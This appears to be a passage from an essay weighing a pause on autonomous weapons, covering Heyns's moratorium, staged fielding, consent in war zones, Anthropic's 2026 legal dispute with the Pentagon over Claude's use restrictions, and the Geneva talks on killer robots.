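The best-known proposal for a pause is Heyns's 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which asked every state to declare a moratorium on at least the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots. According to a synopsis by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), Heyns also praised the Pentagon's 2012 directive for "imposing a form of moratorium", since it held such weapons back unless officials followed certain procedures.

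Heyns's moratorium would have lasted until states agreed on a framework for the weapons, as Innovation Toronto reported, so it could have continued long after researchers understood the effects. It would also have covered testing, which would have made those effects harder to discover. These terms make sense for Heyns, who suspected that killing by machine might be wrong however well the machine worked, but less sense for someone who objects only to deploying weapons before their effects are understood. Britain replied that existing rules were sufficient, while 26 other states accepted that the subject needed more debate, according to UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the United Nations.

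### The case against waiting

If the Army had held back its bomb-disposal robots in 2004 for a three-year study of their effects on soldiers, more soldiers would have died taking bombs apart by hand. Delaying autonomous weapons could also lead to deaths. Quadcopter pilots who work within range of enemy guns could die while officials study a drone that would let them pull back. If Arkin is right that robots will one day obey the laws of war more often than soldiers do, delay could also lead to civilian deaths that the robots would have avoided.

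Rivals may not wait until the effects are understood. In 2010 Singer counted 43 other countries working on military robots, and Russia now reportedly has a drone that can choose its own targets. China's position is a particular problem for supporters of a pause. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists it among 40 countries that had called for new international law on autonomous weapons, but China wanted to restrict only their use. It could then build and store the weapons and break the rule in a war over Taiwan, while the United States would have none if it had followed Heyns's advice.

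This is a good reason to develop weapons that attack ships and aircraft, but a much weaker reason to field a robot that judges whether people carrying shovels are threats. Such a robot would do little to stop an invasion fleet. A rival's new weapon calls for some response, but a jammer or a longer-range missile may work better than a copy of it.

A more basic objection is that some effects appear only in use. Researchers could not have learned in a laboratory how insurgents would respond to the convoy-routing software in Iraq, and an army that insists on knowing such things before it fields a system will never field one. Armies have never fully understood a weapon in advance. European armies had owned machine guns for decades by 1914, but most of their commanders still misjudged what the guns would do to infantry attacks.

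Few people who favour waiting demand complete knowledge, though. They can ask for enough evidence to make a disaster unlikely, which is closer to what drug regulators require. The objection still shows that waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to learn. If the two years of study in the earlier calculation teach the army nothing, it faces the same choice in 2028 as in 2026 and may have lost 100 lives.

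### Fielding in stages

A compromise is to field a few of the weapons in a few places, against targets that are easy to identify, and to expand only if the results are good. This is close to Collingridge's advice. He doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well enough to solve the dilemma, and he wanted people to choose technologies they could still correct after discovering a mistake.

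An army could field an autonomous drone in stages like these:

| Drones | Place and targets | What the army could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Radars and warships, far from civilians | Whether the software works against an enemy who tries to fool it |
| 200 | Tanks and artillery in open country | Whether supervisors still pay attention after several months |
| 2,000 | Tanks and artillery near villages | How civilians and enemy forces change their behaviour |

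Using drones to attack people would need a separate decision, because success against tanks is poor evidence that a drone can tell a farmer from a fighter.

The army has to set its rule for stopping before the first attack, because after a bad result the people responsible for the weapon can always find a reason not to count it, such as a new crew or an old version of the software. Suppose the army commits to stopping if at least three of the first 100 attacks hit the wrong target. A weapon that errs once in 100 attacks would have about an 8 per cent chance of being stopped, and one that errs five times in 100 would have an 88 per cent chance. A stricter rule would catch more bad weapons but also stop more good ones. Even under this rule, three attacks could hit the wrong target before the army stops, and each could kill a family.

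A count of wrong attacks would also not reveal slow damage to officers' judgment. To detect that, the army could test the same officers every year on recorded cases without the software, and compare them with officers who had never used it. It would also need to keep some units working without the software, both for comparison and to have a method to return to if the software caused problems.

The Army unintentionally came close to staged fielding with its three SWORDS robots in Iraq. Keeping them in fixed positions limited the danger, but it also meant the Army learned little about armed ground robots in combat. A trial can be so cautious that it produces little useful information.

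Drone Dominance also proceeds in rounds, with larger orders planned for later rounds. For autonomous weapons, such a schedule would count as staged fielding only if bad results could stop it. The repository in the Senate committee's bill, which the Arms Control Association describes, would help by collecting near misses as well as failures. Near misses happen more often and can reveal a fault before anyone dies.

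### Can people in a war zone consent?

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel regards introducing a new technology as an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he proposes 16 conditions for conducting such experiments responsibly, several of which are hard to meet in a war.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons in a war zone |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Met only after simulations, trials and exercises |
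| Someone monitors the results | Difficult where the army can't reach the site to find out who died |
| The experimenters can stop and are willing to | They can, but may be unwilling in the middle of a losing battle |
| They scale up gradually and avoid becoming dependent on the technology | Possible with staged fielding, if the army keeps other weapons and the people trained to use them |
| A democratically legitimate body approves | Congress could, but the farmers don't elect it |
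| The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can leave | Mostly impossible for civilians |
| Risks and benefits fall fairly | Doubtful if soldiers get the protection and farmers take the risk |
| Someone repairs the harm or compensates for it | Money can help a family but can't undo a death |

Van de Poel's conditions about approval, information, influence and leaving serve some of the same purposes as informed consent. He does not insist on each person's consent, which nobody could obtain from everyone near a new power station, for example.

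US soldiers have partly consented to the experiment of deploying robots before their effects are understood. They volunteered for the army and can vote for Congress, but a private can't refuse to patrol beside a robot. Enemy fighters don't consent to any weapon, and hardly anyone thinks they have to. Farmers are a harder case, because if the army tells them which road a robot is watching, the people planting bombs will find out and use another road. A farmer who wants to leave the experiment has to leave his land. His government could consent for him, but a government that depends on American troops may not feel free to refuse.

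Civilians don't consent to artillery either, so a lack of consent can't by itself rule out a weapon. Emergency medicine suggests a better standard. US rules let doctors test a treatment on patients too ill to consent only if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the patient stands to benefit directly, and the researchers consult the community beforehand.

By analogy, an army could try an autonomous weapon near civilians only if it had good reason to think the weapon would endanger them less than whatever it would otherwise use. A drone that attacks artillery with a small charge might qualify if the alternative was a 500-pound bomb. The robot that watches for diggers would not qualify yet, because there is no public evidence that it would kill fewer farmers than an officer watching the same road by camera.

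### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to make the department wait. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that had always barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic nonetheless won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

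On 26 February, the company's chief executive gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger US troops and civilians. The weapons would also need guardrails that did not exist yet. He argued for a delay rather than a permanent ban, since he thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

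Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the military did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). But he rejected letting any company dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. The Pentagon also feared that people could die if the model refused a request during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

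On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and the courts have reached a different result under each.

On 27 August the district court in California ruled that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in one law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a sensitive system, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one under the other law, which covers the risk of sabotage by "any person". According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw "no reason to doubt"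 the company's good intentions but thought intentions were irrelevant. The dissenting judge thought this law, like the first, required malice.

The courts also differed on whether Claude itself was a risk. The district court found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and had no technical means of enforcing its terms of use. The appeals court was more concerned about training. Before delivery, a company can train a model to refuse certain tasks, so the model might constrain an operation even if nobody at Anthropic intervenes, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

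For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but the wider bans on Anthropic are not in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

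Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are reliable enough to use. The Pentagon has a strong argument that officials who answer to voters should choose a country's weapons, and that a commander can't consult a supplier during a battle. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a manufacturer who expects a product to fail should be free to refuse to sell it for that purpose, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

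One company's refusal can achieve only so much, because Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon contracts and many autonomous weapons don't use language models. Other companies now have less reason to refuse. Trump's June memorandum tells officials to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

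### The Geneva talks

A treaty could partly answer the objection that rivals won't wait, because it could bind them too. The obvious forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so a few countries can block the rest. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States, Russia, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations in 2021. The United States proposed working on a code of conduct instead.

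The members met again in Geneva in November 2026. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). About 100 of the 128 member countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

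On 21 November, after five days of discussion, countries at the UN talks agreed on a compromise. The experts have two years to draft an instrument and will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

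Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before, Anews reported. Both reactions are reasonable, because agreeing to write a text goes further than the members' 2021 agreement to consider proposals, but a nonbinding text would leave each country free to carry on as before.

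Two years is also a long time at the current pace. By late 2028 the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command should have been operating for a year, and the military hopes to have bought hundreds of thousands of attack drones. Governments would then still have to ratify any binding treaty. On Collingridge's account, rules will be harder to introduce once armies have organised themselves around the weapons.

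Countries that want to move faster could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Nobody could block it, but the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

Checking compliance would be difficult in either case, because a software update can turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one without changing its appearance. Inspectors would need records of who or what selected each target, and armies may refuse to hand those over during a war. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might be somewhat easier to enforce than a general rule about human control. Investigators could look for people whom such weapons had killed, though they would still have to show that no operator had chosen the victims.

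### Facts and values

Some of the disagreement about waiting is factual. Nobody knows how many soldiers would die because of a two-year delay, whether China would keep a treaty, or how long an army would take to relearn a lost moral skill. These questions have answers, even if they are hard to find in time. Whether Claude could safely guide a weapon is also a factual question, and Amodei's reliability objection should weaken if the technology improves enough.

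His dispute with the Pentagon was also about authority. Both sides said they did not want AI to run weapons without human involvement, at least for now. But even if they agreed on every test result, they could still disagree about whether a company may set conditions on how an elected government uses its product.

The calculation about the new robot involves both factual and moral questions. The 50 lives a year, the 200 deaths and the two years of study are guesses about facts. But someone could accept all of them and still reject the conclusion, because the calculation gives a soldier's death the same weight as a farmer's and treats killing someone by mistake as no worse than failing to save someone. Anyone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a human being would find the calculation irrelevant, along with any evidence that waiting might produce.

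The burden of proof is a question of values too, though people often argue about it as a question of fact. Two generals can agree on what the same limited test results show and still give opposite orders if one wants to field the robot unless someone shows that it is dangerous and the other wants to hold it back until someone shows that it is safe.
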